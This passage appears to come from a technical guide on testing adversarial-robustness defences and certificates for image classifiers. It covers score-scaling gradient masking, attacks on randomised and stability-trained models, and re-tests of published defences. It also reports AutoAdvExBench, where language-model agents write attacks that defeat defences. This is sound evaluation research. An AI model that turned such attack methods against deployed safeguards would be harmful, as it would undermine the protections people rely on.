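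For normalised networks, the evaluator should vary the loss and the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't make a network more robust, but it can disable an attack that uses cross-entropy. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of 0.5 and its code multiplies the scores by 400. The margin becomes 200, so the softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number to store. The program rounds the correct class's probability to 1 and the others to 0, so the input gradient of the cross-entropy is zero.

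Croce and Hein's loss based on score differences avoids this:

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 2.1, 1.6 and 1.1, the loss is −0.5/1.0 = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 400 does not change it. The choice can decide the result of a test. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under the version with this loss.

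Rescaling a model's scores isn't always enough to expose a weak defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that compares an image's embedding with a fixed centre for each class. The highest score was near 0 and the others were near −200. Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. They then searched for perturbations that move the embedding directly towards the centre of a wrong class, which lowered accuracy below 0.5%.

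For **stability training**, the evaluator should vary the kind of perturbation and the distance that the attack tries to change. A network trained on random noise needs a test with searched perturbations, and one trained on searched perturbations needs a stronger search than training used, as the failure of adversarial logit pairing showed. If other software uses the embedding, the attack should maximise the distance or angle between the original and perturbed embeddings. Another useful target is the embedding of an image from a different class. If the perturbed image's embedding matches it, everything computed from the embedding changes too, including the output of a detector meant to catch attacks. This attack always succeeded against one CIFAR-10 defence that classified images from such features.

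A defence that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images can also be weak even if the claim made for it survives testing. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claim for a defence that combined such a penalty with adversarial training, but the claim was only 16% accuracy at a radius of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training kept more than 70%.

Each new set of training choices needs its own test, because results for one network may not hold for another trained by the same method. Talluri cites a 2025 paper in which Li and colleagues found that TRADES, the method that weighs accuracy against stability, can obfuscate gradients under certain combinations of batch size, penalty weight and learning rate.

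To test **gradient diversity**, the evaluator should vary the number of random draws and which of the defence's networks to attack. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step when attacking randomised models. Their suite lowered the published accuracy in all nine tests of such models, and by more than 10 points in seven of them. Twenty draws may be too few, so the evaluator should increase the number until accuracy stops falling. If the defence picks one of a few networks, the evaluator should also attack each one individually, as Dbouk and Shanbhag did with ARC.

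Tests of randomised defences also need a rule for what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues, in some tests, counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defence misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could defeat it by submitting the same image until it made a mistake. A report should therefore give the error rate on repeated unaltered inputs and the number of attempts allowed.

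Testing a claim about transfer requires substitute models that resemble the target. *Beware the Black-Box* describes an attacker who sends training images to the defended model and trains a substitute on the labels it returns. It tests nine defences, including the ensemble method ADP, and finds that seven improve security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

### Testing certificates with attacks

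If an attack succeeds with a perturbation clearly shorter than the certified radius, the certificate is false. The error may be in the code, the pixel scale, the norm or the bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a 1-Lipschitz network's predictions on ten images hold within an L2 radius of 0.25. For each image, the evaluator searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the prediction.

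| Image | Prediction on unaltered image | Reported radius | Shortest successful change found | Corrected radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 5 | Correct | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 6 | Correct | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 7 | Correct | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 8 | Correct | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
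| 9 | Correct | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 10 | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Images 1 to 5 are correctly classified and have a reported radius of at least 0.25, so the reported certified accuracy is 50%. Images 1 to 7 are correctly classified and withstand every attack up to 0.25, so accuracy under attack is 70%. The reported radius for image 4 is wrong, because it is 0.33 and a change of 0.29 alters the prediction. The totals don't reveal this error, since certified accuracy is below accuracy under attack, as it should be, and an attack limited to 0.25 would have missed it. The evaluator should therefore search up to each image's own certified radius and compare the results image by image. The test should include misclassified images such as image 10, since their certificates also guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

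One false certificate means the others may be false too, so the evaluator can't just remove image 4 and report 40%. If the program assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 when the valid bound was 1.25, every radius must be divided by 1.25, which gives the last column. Images 1 to 4 then have valid certificates at 0.25, and the true robust accuracy on the ten images lies between 40% and 70%.

Images 5, 6 and 7 are undecided. For image 7, the distance to the decision boundary is between 0.10 and 0.31, so the certificate could be too small by a factor of about three, or the attack could have missed a smaller change. Brau and colleagues define a *complete* verifier as one that gives a counterexample whenever a prediction is not robust. Such a verifier could settle these three cases if the network is small enough.

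A better attack can narrow the gap between a model's verified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a verified accuracy of 93.32% at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. Its published accuracy under attack was 96.38%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, so most of the roughly three-point gap came from a weak attack and little from a loose proof.

Certificates from randomised smoothing need a slightly different test because they have a failure probability, usually 0.1%. At that rate, one false certificate among 1,000 would be unsurprising, but ten would point to an error. The evaluator also has to classify enough noisy copies of the perturbed image to be sure that the majority class has changed.

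These tests are worth running even on established software. Tobler and colleagues used attacks to expose false certificates from GloRo's reference code, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three neural network verifiers.

### Re-tests of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended model. Nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but these were often reused from work on an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to represent different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of the share of all defences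 that would fail. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

No single attack strategy worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAdvExBench tests this conclusion by having language models write the attacks. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of its value on unaltered images.

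Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works through four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 published implementations it completed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful model on this set.

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a single function from image to scores | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
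| Extend it to a successful iterative attack | 11 |

The final success rate was 21%. On the simplified versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet defeated 13 of 24 defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 18. On the published code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated only six or nine of 51 (the paper gives both figures). No model that reached a defence with obfuscated gradients found a way around them. No model defeated any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions it lacks.

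The agent failed to break 40 implementations, but this does not show that they are robust, because it never got 20 of them to run in the required form. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack is not a definitive break, because their versions of some defences may use poor settings. Much stronger coding models have appeared since early 2025, so the success rates are out of date. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that human attackers were still often more successful than automated ones against defences of language models.

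Talluri's tool screens models for obfuscated gradients before running attacks that need more computation. He reports that it was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure measures false alarms but not how many models with obfuscated gradients the tool missed, so an evaluator still has to attack the models it clears.
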